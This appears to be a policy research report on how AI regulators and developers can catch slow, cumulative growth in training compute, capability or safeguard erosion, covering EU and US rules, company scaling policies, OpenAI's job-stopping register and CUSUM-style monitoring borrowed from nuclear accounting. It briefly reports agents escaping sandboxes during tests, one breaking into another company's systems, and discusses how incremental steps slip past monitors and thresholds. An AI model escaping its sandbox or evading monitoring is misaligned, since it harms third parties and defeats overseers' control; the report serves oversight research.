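No single addition reaches the one-third limit, whichever model is used as the base, but together the four companies add as much computing as the provider originally used. A cumulative rule with the same limit would have applied from the second company's modification.

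The guidelines don't provide for adding up the work of successive modifiers. The test compares "the modification", in the singular, with "the original model", which the Commission doesn't define. The more natural reading is that this means the first model, because a modifier who stays below the one-third threshold never becomes a provider. After four small modifications, the company that trained the first model is still the only provider, and therefore the only "original provider".

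If the rule instead compared each addition with the compute used to train the model that company received, it would be even weaker, because the permitted addition would grow at every step. Four modifiers who each added just under a third could multiply the total by almost (4/3)⁴, or 3.16. Training compute would rise from 2 × 10²⁵ to about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without any modifier counting as a new provider.

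The guidelines also don't cover the case where one modifier changes the same model in several rounds. Adding those rounds together would match the treatment of a provider's own updates, and otherwise the test would be very easy to evade. But this is an inference, and a modifier could dispute it.

The Commission has some ways to deal with successive modifiers. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could find that a smaller modification had significantly changed the model. If the modifiers were secretly working for the original provider, their computing would count toward that provider's total. These powers would help against a deliberate scheme, but they don't require four strangers to tell each other or the Commission what they have done.

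A stronger defence is that the first provider remains responsible for its model. The European Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own assessment. That is plausible when one company adds 25 per cent to the training compute, but much less so when a chain of companies, some of which the provider may not know about, together double it.

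If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing went into the original model, and the original has systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. All four companies in the example exceed this, so all four would be providers if they didn't know the first company's figure, and none would be if it were published. The permitted error of 30 per cent also makes the result uncertain. If the estimate is 2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10²⁵, which puts the limit between 4.7 and 8.7 × 10²⁴. An addition of 5 × 10²⁴ might be above or below it.

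The one-third test can also let a model cross the main threshold unnoticed. If a provider uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, or 31 per cent as much, the modified model has a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. The modifier isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the original provider's own total hasn't changed, so neither has a clear duty to notify. If the modifier had added 3 × 10²⁴, it would have become a provider, and the total it had to report would have included the computing used to produce the parameters it started from.

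When different companies train a model in turn, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification once it is reasonably certain that the original and added computing together will exceed the threshold. This wouldn't help with the model that began at 2 × 10²⁵, which had already passed the threshold, so regulators would also need a trigger based on growth since the last full assessment. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a 15 per cent limit on the combined total of several rounds, which would have caught the first of the four modifiers. Both approaches depend on each company passing an accurate running total to the next.

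### Small comparisons in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its systemic-risk part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is largely about risks and capabilities, so a different kind of accumulation matters. A provider can get lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the provider could then use that model as the reference for the next, small differences might add up to a large one.

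To qualify for a given risk, such as help with biological weapons, the new model must meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. And it must have no known difference that could materially increase the risk. Providers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

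The provider of a qualifying model doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. Providers normally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip these updates if a model qualifies for every risk they have identified. They must still explain to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, why the model and its reference meet the conditions.

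The reference model must meet stricter conditions. It must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the full process of assessing and reducing risk, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Whether these conditions prevent a chain depends on what counts as completing the full process. Suppose model B gets lighter treatment because it resembles model A, and the provider then wants to use B as the reference for model C. The European Commission doesn't expressly forbid this. A provider could argue that B completed everything the Code required of it, since the exemptions are part of the Code.

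The rule for a reference that loses its status supports the opposite conclusion. If A stops being a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another reference for B or to complete the parts of the full process that B had skipped or reduced. B hasn't completed the full process while it relies on those exemptions, so it shouldn't qualify as a reference.

This is the better reading. Suppose A scores 50 on a benchmark and each successor gains one point, which the provider considers minor. If every model could serve as the reference for the next, the twentieth successor would score 70 without any successor having had an external evaluation. If only fully assessed models can be references, the provider has to compare the twentieth successor with A, and a 20-point gain would be hard to call minor. This has a similar effect to the fixed comparison in the medical simulations by Feng and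 colleagues, except that the baseline can move after a full assessment. Adding one sentence that bars exempted models from serving as references would remove the ambiguity.

Models released before the chapter appeared are a weaker baseline, because they may never have gone through the full process. But their number can't grow, so a provider can't use them to build a chain. These older models should also become less useful as comparisons for new ones as frontier models improve.

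### American laws

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order left open how to treat later fine-tuning. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for anyone conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations. If a developer divided its training into several runs, the rule would have counted each run separately. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

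California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ operations, but it explicitly counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ passes the limit. The EU's lower limit works in much the same way. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's annex on synthetic data, merged models and discarded experiments, so developers have to decide more of the accounting themselves.

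SB 53 doesn't add up the work of separate companies either. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the 10²⁶ limit. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and four others each add 5 × 10²⁵ more. None of the four is a frontier developer, although together they have used as much computing as the first company. A single company that carried out all four rounds would apparently be covered. The European rules are less clear about repeated rounds by one modifier.

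The California law also requires frontier developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain how they decide when a modification is substantial. The law doesn't set a percentage or a baseline, so a developer could compare each version only with the previous one.

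New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to counting a whole programme together. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above 100 million dollars, or one distilled from a frontier model at a cost above 5 million dollars. A developer's spending on several frontier models would therefore have counted together, even if the models had different names.

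Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. They replaced the spending test for large developers with a revenue test of 500 million dollars. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Revenue is easier for a regulator to check than computing costs, but it indicates a company's size rather than how much training it has accumulated.

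### Raising the threshold, and deciding what counts as one model

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU also move to 10²⁶ FLOP. They think 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would rather focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties.

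A higher limit would let regulators examine each model more thoroughly but leave more room for accumulation below it. The model in the European example, which reached 4 × 10²⁵ after four modifiers, would never enter the systemic-risk class through its compute. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the limit twice a year and expect it to keep rising while the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold annually. That would help regulators find the most advanced models, but not a dangerous capability that has come to need little compute. The Commission could still designate a model for its capabilities, but only after noticing it.

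Erben and colleagues are less confident about what counts as one model. They ask when fine-tuning creates a new model and how regulators should classify a model that contains parts of others. They also doubt that separate training runs will remain the norm, since developers may come to train models continuously, with no obvious start or end. A provider would then have no single moment at which to notify. They suggest the duty to notify could arise when a provider commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

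The European lifecycle rule partly resolves these doubts, because it treats one provider's continuous updates as part of the same model. But the rule depends on identifying a large pre-training run at the start of the lifecycle. If a developer built its next model from parts of several old ones without another such run, it could be unclear which lifecycle the new model belonged to, even though the Commission's annex would count the computing used to make all the parts.

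## When do developers' own rules call for a fresh evaluation?

Regulators can use a compute limit to decide which models to examine, but not when a developer that keeps training should repeat the examination. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set fixed numbers for when to repeat it. The company loosened them a year later and dropped them in 2026.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

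In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also committed to testing every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic inferred effective compute from a model's performance, such as its loss on a test set, by estimating how much compute a model trained with older methods would have needed to do as well. This method doesn't require choosing a yearly rate of efficiency growth. But the figure depends on which tests are used, and the company still called this an open research question in 2025.

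When tests are run at intervals, a model can pass a dangerous level between two of them. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. Suppose that level is 6 units, so the tests give a warning from 1 unit upwards. In the worst case, the company tests a model at just under 1 unit, finds nothing, and gets the warning at the next test, at just under 4 units. The model is then still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, and training could continue within that margin while the testers worked. If they confirmed the warning and stronger safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause. If the warning margin were smaller than the interval between tests, a model could go from a clean result to a dangerous level before the next test.

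Anthropic tried to create the margin by making the warning easy to trigger. For autonomy, it chose tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Because half-trained models can fail a test simply for lack of the fine-tuning that normally comes at the end of training, the company promised to give them some fine-tuning before testing. It also thought that more dangerous models might need testing after every twofold rise.

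### Why the interval became longer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the October 2024 revision of the company's rule. It required a full assessment of a model if automated tests showed a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

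This rule was cumulative. The comparison was with the last fully assessed model, so the gains of the versions in between counted together.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six to improve the quality of its tests. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished its latest round three days late, and the extra time had improved its elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Rushed tests like these can miss capabilities the model already has.

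SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' safety frameworks, called the 2024 revision a step backwards, mainly because it replaced precise thresholds and measures with qualitative descriptions. Anthropic's case for the longer interval is reasonable but incomplete. Being three days late is a weak reason to add three months, and a developer can run quick tests more often than thorough ones. The revised policy did include quick preliminary tests. But Anthropic had no good way to measure how much new fine-tuning methods and tools improved its models, so it used calendar time as a stand-in.

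The loss of the sixfold margin was more serious. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its methods. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. The new policy replaced the margin with informal forecasts. That was honest, but it left a fourfold interval with no stated margin to compare it with. If a model tested just below a threshold, the official in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise.

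Google DeepMind and OpenAI also started with numerical thresholds. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests after a twofold rise in effective compute. The wide spread among companies doing similar work suggests none had a firm basis for its figure. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly, and said it might test more often if progress made its safety margin inadequate.

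### How long a fourfold rise takes

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor e, effective compute grows by g × e. The time for a fourfold rise, in months, is

12 × ln 4 / ln(g × e).

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year and quadruples in 6.1 months. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows by a factor of 30 a year and quadruples in 4.9 months. The table adds two rates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which illustrates normal progress with a factor of 9 a year and doubled progress with a factor of 81.

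| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a fourfold rise | Rise in three months | Rise in six months | Rise in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.6 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 6.1 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 4.9 months | 2.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 81 | 3.8 months | 3.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |

If growth is 15-fold a year, testing every six months is nearly equivalent to testing after each fourfold increase. At 30-fold a year, six months of growth uses up almost all of a sixfold margin. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month, and after those seven months the increase would be 7.3-fold, which exceeds the margin. The original three-month interval would have stayed within the margin even at the fastest rate in the table, because three months plus a month of testing gives a 4.3-fold increase.

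A fixed evaluation schedule works worst when progress speeds up, for instance because AI systems have begun to do much of the research. A trigger based on effective compute adjusts automatically, but only if the developer can measure the rise in effective compute. If the developer can't, scheduled evaluations protect better, provided that someone shortens the interval between them as progress accelerates.

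Effective compute also grows less evenly than the yearly rates suggest. Suppose a developer trains a new model for 100 days at constant speed, with 16 times the effective compute of the last model it assessed. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on about day 6, reaches four times that amount on day 25 and six times on day 37 or 38. If the old model had only just passed its tests, the testers would have less than two weeks between the fourfold check and the level of concern. With steady growth of 15 times a year, they would have nearly two months. The developer would have to test very quickly or pause the run for testing.

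Post-training can use up the margin even faster. A single new technique could do so in the weeks it takes to apply, if it is worth more than a sixfold increase in training compute. Gains that large are within the range that Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023. A six-month count would not help unless someone noticed and ordered an early assessment.

### Risk Reports in place of fixed triggers

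Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The timing rules no longer include a fourfold rise. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model.

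The comparison is still usefully cumulative in one way, because a small update that gets no public analysis doesn't become part of the baseline, and its gains count towards the next comparison. But a short analysis published with a new model can move the baseline just as a full Risk Report can, and the company decides what "significantly" means. For internal models, the 30 days start when the company makes its determination, so they don't limit how long the company can take to make it.

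Each Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may appear six months later. If Anthropic starts using an internal model just after the date a report describes, that model might not appear in a report for seven months. According to the table, effective compute could have risen by a factor of 4.9 or 7.3 in that time. Anthropic may well test its models more often than it publishes.

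Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, and it thinks it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its experience in early 2026 supports the second reason. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked. A rule about when to repeat a test is less useful once the test can no longer settle whether a model has passed the threshold.

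The first reason is a stronger argument against promising to pause than against promising to test. A company that pauses alone could lose its position in the field, while testing at a known interval takes staff time and perhaps causes some delay. Anthropic could have dropped the unconditional pause and kept a numerical trigger for testing, with a smaller interval to make up for the uncertain margin. The new reports cover more than the old tests did, including the state of the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. But outsiders can no longer check whether a rise in capability should have prompted a report, only whether a report is late.

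### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser about timing, stating that risk assessments "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

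In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models caused this harm before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says more generally that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing it.

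OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out three stages for a model. In research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available to others. Before each move to the next stage, the model needs a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

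These reviews are well suited to catching a change in what a model can reach, but less so to catching growth within a stage. Suppose a model passes the review for internal use and OpenAI then improves it in ten rounds of training, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.2. Together the rounds multiply it by 6.2, which is more than Anthropic's old margin. But the model has stayed in the same stage throughout, so it gets another review only if one of those rounds prompts one for some other reason.

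OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, contains a possible reason for a fresh evaluation. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment.

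### A central register of jobs

Six weeks later, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central register of its research computing jobs that request output from models. The register gives each job an identifier (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Whenever a job requests output, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, the software starts rejecting its requests within 35 seconds of the order. It also rejects every request if the register fails. Any research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case.

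The check is in the software that runs the models because researchers write and change their own job code all the time. One job may use several models, and a stop order applies to all of them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

As described, the system approves and stops individual jobs, and the published accounts mention no running total of compute or capability across them. Twenty jobs could each have permission and a valid safety case, yet together take a model well beyond what any of those cases covered. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has stopped a job.

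The register could still support a cumulative rule with little extra work. If each identifier also recorded the starting model, the resulting model and the compute used, OpenAI could add up the compute behind any version. A safety case could then state how much further training it covers, and the register could block new jobs once the total reached that amount. The total would have one large gap, because it would leave out ordinary pre-training on existing text. The register controls requests for model output. Reinforcement learning makes these requests constantly, since the model has to attempt tasks, but pre-training doesn't need them. OpenAI would have to add pre-training compute from other records.

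### Safeguards that weaken a little at a time

Safeguards may stay fixed as capability rises, but they can also weaken in small steps, through exceptions that each seem reasonable. A research team's agents may need wider permissions to finish a project, or staff may remove a monitoring rule that raises too many false alarms.

Suppose a monitor covers 99 per cent of what a company's agents do, and the company then grants eight exceptions, each exempting another 1 per cent. Coverage is still 91 per cent, but the unmonitored share has risen from 1 to 9 per cent. If the agents also do four times as much work, they take 36 times as many unmonitored actions as before. Each of those actions could also do more harm if the agents have become more capable. A reviewer who looked only at the latest exception would see coverage fall by one percentage point.

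Anthropic partly guards against this. It must keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or disclose noteworthy departures, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. But the required review compares current practice with the previous report, so a slow decline could look minor in each review. The commitment on risk also doesn't cover temporary changes, although a series of them can last as long as a permanent change.

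The frameworks themselves have also changed step by step. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval, dropped the fixed margin, excluded more kinds of insider from one of its security standards and made its commitment to pause conditional. It explained most of these changes and added some protections, such as a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. With each version, it publishes a list of changes from the previous one, so readers have to compare the first policy with the latest themselves to see the total change.

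Competition can push in the same direction. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. If several developers have such a clause, one company can use another's relaxed requirements to justify relaxing its own. Anthropic anticipated this in 2023 and measured risk against a world without other companies' advanced models, so that it could not use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for its own. Its 2026 policy keeps a similar baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons, suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic may now also justify going ahead partly by citing the risks that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role, its board and the trust that helps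 oversee the company must approve the report.

A cumulative rule for safeguards would require developers to list every exception in force, give each an expiry date and test the protections with all the exceptions active. Developers would then compare the result with that of the strongest version so far, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues compared each medical program with every version approved before it.

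Such tests would also reveal faults that nobody approved. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox and consulted an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the automatic stop OpenAI expected did not happen. Staff were unsure whether to end the run, and ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

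## How can a slow rise in capability be told from measurement noise?

Testing the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, because models answer partly at random and testers vary small details of the procedure. If a new version scores half a point higher than the last one, the difference may be due to improvement or chance. The size of the error and the choice of which measurements to compare both affect how long a developer must wait to find out.

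### Test scores: comparing with the last version or the first

Suppose a model's true score rises by 6 points over 12 updates, or 0.5 points per update. Each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 1 point. A comparison of two scores contains both errors. Their variances, the squares of the standard deviations, add up, so the difference has an error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. Dividing the true rise by this error gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

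latest version against its predecessor: 0.5 / 1.41 ≈ 0.35

latest version against the first: 6 / 1.41 ≈ 4.2

The error is the same in both lines, so comparing with the first version makes the rise twelve times as large without adding noise.

*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard that nuclear inspectors use to judge whether such a ratio is high enough. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so they sound the alarm when a result is at least 1.65 standard deviations above zero. To catch a real change 95 per cent of the time, the change must be another 1.65 standard deviations higher, so the ratio has to reach 3.3. The comparison with the first version easily meets this standard, but the comparison with the predecessor sets off the alarm only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if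 nothing had changed. Repeating that comparison after each of the 12 updates doesn't solve the problem, because 12 tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate have nearly an even chance of producing at least one false alarm.

If the rise is steady, fitting a straight line through all 13 measurements, instead of comparing only the first and last, raises the ratio to about 6.7.

Comparing levels also removes errors that are the same for every model. If a test gives every model a score 3 points too high, subtracting one score from another cancels the 3 points. This works only while the test stays the same.

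### Monthly compute: adding up a flow

Computing power used per month behaves differently, because it has to be summed. Suppose a company uses 0.5 units more each month than it declares, and an outside monitor estimates each month's use with an independent error of 1 unit. For a single month the ratio is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. Over 12 months the hidden use comes to 6 units, but all 12 errors are in the total as well, giving

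6 / √12 ≈ 1.7.

The rise is the same 6 units as in the first example, but the ratio is less than half as large because a sum gains a new error every month. A comparison of two scores contains only two errors, however many updates lie between them. After n months the ratio is 0.5 × √n, so it takes about 44 months to reach 3.3.

Now add an error that all the months share. The monitor may have misjudged how efficiently the company's chips run, say, and so be wrong in the same direction every time. If this error has a standard deviation of 0.5, it contributes 12 × 0.5 = 6 units to the yearly total, as much as the hidden use itself. The ratio becomes

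6 / √(12 + 6²) ≈ 0.87.

Waiting longer barely helps, because the shared error grows at the same rate as the hidden use, so the ratio can never exceed 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The monitor would learn more by finding out how efficient the chips are.

| Comparison | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of an alarm, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Score against predecessor | 0.35 | 10% |
| Score against first version | 4.2 | over 99% |
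| One month's compute | 0.5 | 13% |
| Twelve months' compute | 1.7 | 53% |
| Twelve months' compute, with shared error | 0.87 | 22% |

### The cumulative-sum test

These calculations assume that the monitor knows when the rise began and looks once, at the end. In practice it has to watch continuously. The usual tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It works on standardised readings

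y = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the new measurement, μ the normal level and σ the standard deviation of the error. After each reading, the monitor updates a running sum:

S_new = max(0, S_old + y − k).

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum S exceeds a limit h. The chart subtracts an allowance k from every reading, so ordinary noise tends to pull the sum back towards zero. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of low readings can't offset a later rise and hide it, as it could in a plain running total.

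*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through 15 simulated readings with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The normal level is 50 and the error 5. After the seventh reading the true level rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. At that point the sum stands at 0.14, and it then develops as follows:

| Reading | y | Sum after subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
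| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change. A test that flagged only individual readings beyond 3 standard deviations would not have raised an alarm. The highest of the 15 readings, 2.14, was the fourth, which came before the change.

The same chapter gives the average number of readings each test needs. Both tests here watch for falls as well as rises.

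| True change, in standard deviations | Single-reading test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM finds small changes about four times as fast as the single-reading test and gives fewer false alarms. The single-reading test is slightly faster for large changes, and according to the chapter, inspectors often run both together.

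The company hiding 0.5 units a month is in the second row. With monthly readings, CUSUM would take more than three years on average to detect it. By a standard approximation, lowering the limit h from 5 to 4 cuts the delay from 38 readings to about 27, but false alarms then come about every 170 readings instead of every 465. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, the best allowance k is half the change one wants to catch, since this gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how slow a rise is worth catching. If the true excess is smaller than k, the sum tends to fall between unusually high readings, and the alarm may take a very long time.

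After a large change, such as a new training method, the monitor can detect a rise sooner by starting the sum at half the alarm threshold (h/2) instead of zero. For a rise of one standard deviation, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms drops only from 465 readings to 430.

CUSUM helps less with test scores. In the first example, the gap from the original version grows by 0.5 points with every update. With no noise and an exactly known baseline, the sum passes 5 at the sixth update, when the model has gained 3 points. A single-reading test against the same baseline does about as well, because its limit is also 3 points. CUSUM is more useful when the rise is slower relative to the error, or when the quantity is a flow.

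### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of this problem. Some plants handle plutonium as liquid or powder, so nobody can count it like bars of gold. The operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock, and calculates the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Without measurement errors, the balance would be zero unless plutonium had gone missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, which it calls a significant quantity. By the 3.3 rule, the error in a balance can then be at most 2.4 kilograms. Bonner and colleagues, most of them at the IAEA, give the example of a plant that processes 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5 per cent, which gives its yearly balance an error of 4 kilograms. A loss of 8 kilograms is only twice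 that error, so inspectors would catch it about 64 per cent of the time.

More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect but can make gradual theft harder to detect. If someone takes 8 kilograms in a day, the loss stands out better against one month's throughput than against a year's. But according to Bonner and colleagues, Avenhaus and Jaech showed in 1981 that a thief who spreads the loss in the least visible pattern is *more* likely to be caught by one annual balance than by twelve monthly ones. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so an error in measuring it makes one balance too high and the next too low. These errors cancel in the annual balance. Similarly, the gains in test scores between neighbouring versions are noisy, but they add up to the last score minus the first, so errors in the intermediate scores cancel.

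Inspectors responded by combining tests, some tuned to sudden losses and some to gradual ones. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances at a small plant, with a steady monthly loss of 0.3 times the error in one balance. They allowed a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per year. Testing each balance separately caught the loss in 7 per cent of simulations, and a plain running total caught it in 26 per cent. A pair of CUSUM tests, one for each kind of loss, caught it in 74 per cent. The best possible test, which requires knowing the pattern of the theft in advance, caught it in 82 per cent.

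Then they doubled the systematic measurement error, the part that repeats from month to month, from 1 to 2 per cent. The best possible test's detection rate fell to 11 per cent, and no practical test did better. This result is the nuclear counterpart of the 0.87 calculated above. The pair of CUSUM tests still detected a sudden loss of ten times the monthly amount in 52 to 98 per cent of simulations, depending on when it happened.

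Inspectors also have to know how large their measurement errors are. When Bonner and colleagues made the error estimates uncertain, the plain running total's chance of catching one four-month loss ranged from 11 to 92 per cent, while the best CUSUM tests' chance stayed above 95 per cent. That is a strong argument for using CUSUM tests on AI, where nobody has measured the errors as carefully as nuclear laboratories have measured theirs.

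Real plants have done worse than the simulations. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, collected examples for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. According to a 1990 estimate for Japan's large Rokkasho plant, a 1 per cent error and yearly stocktaking would make any loss below 246 kilograms, or about 30 significant quantities, hard to distinguish from error. At a fuel plant in Tokai, 69 kilograms had gone unaccounted for by 1994, and the operator said it was stuck inside the equipment. Resolving this took more than two years and 100 million dollars' worth of dismantling, cleaning and new equipment. At Thorp, a British plant whose operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational, a pipe leak of 190 kilograms of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months, although the accounting staff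 did find the first sign of it before any safety instrument did.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports have since 2001, but the gain would be modest. If the IAEA tolerated one false alarm every five years at a plant like Rokkasho, instead of one every twenty, the smallest loss it could reliably catch would fall from 246 to about 186 kilograms. Better measurement would help far more. Lyman also complains that the agency left unexplained discrepancies open for years because it was reluctant to treat them as violations. That complaint is harder to answer, since a more sensitive alarm is little use if nobody is obliged to resolve it.

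The IAEA does at least have a principled way to think about how quickly an alarm must come. It defines a "conversion time", which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. An alarm that takes longer than this is too late. The AI counterpart would be the time between a model gaining a dangerous ability and someone being able to use it, which could be very short for a model already in public use.

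### A model of dangerous capability tests

Nuclear accounting treats measurement errors as equally likely to go either way, but tests of dangerous capabilities are more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, whereas a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt or tools. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds a theoretical model around this asymmetry.

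They place danger on a single scale, with a true level that rises over time. Tests aim at different points on the scale, and the estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. There are no false positives, so the estimate can only be too low. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than g units is

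e^(−k × g).

The average shortfall is therefore 1/k when the true level is well above zero. More or better tests raise k, which reduces the shortfall but never eliminates it.

Bova and colleagues compare two programmes of testing, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per step, and crosses a threshold at 5. The better programme notices the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and the weaker one after 1.5, when it notices at all. The weaker programme misses it altogether slightly less than 10 per cent of the time. (Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures.)

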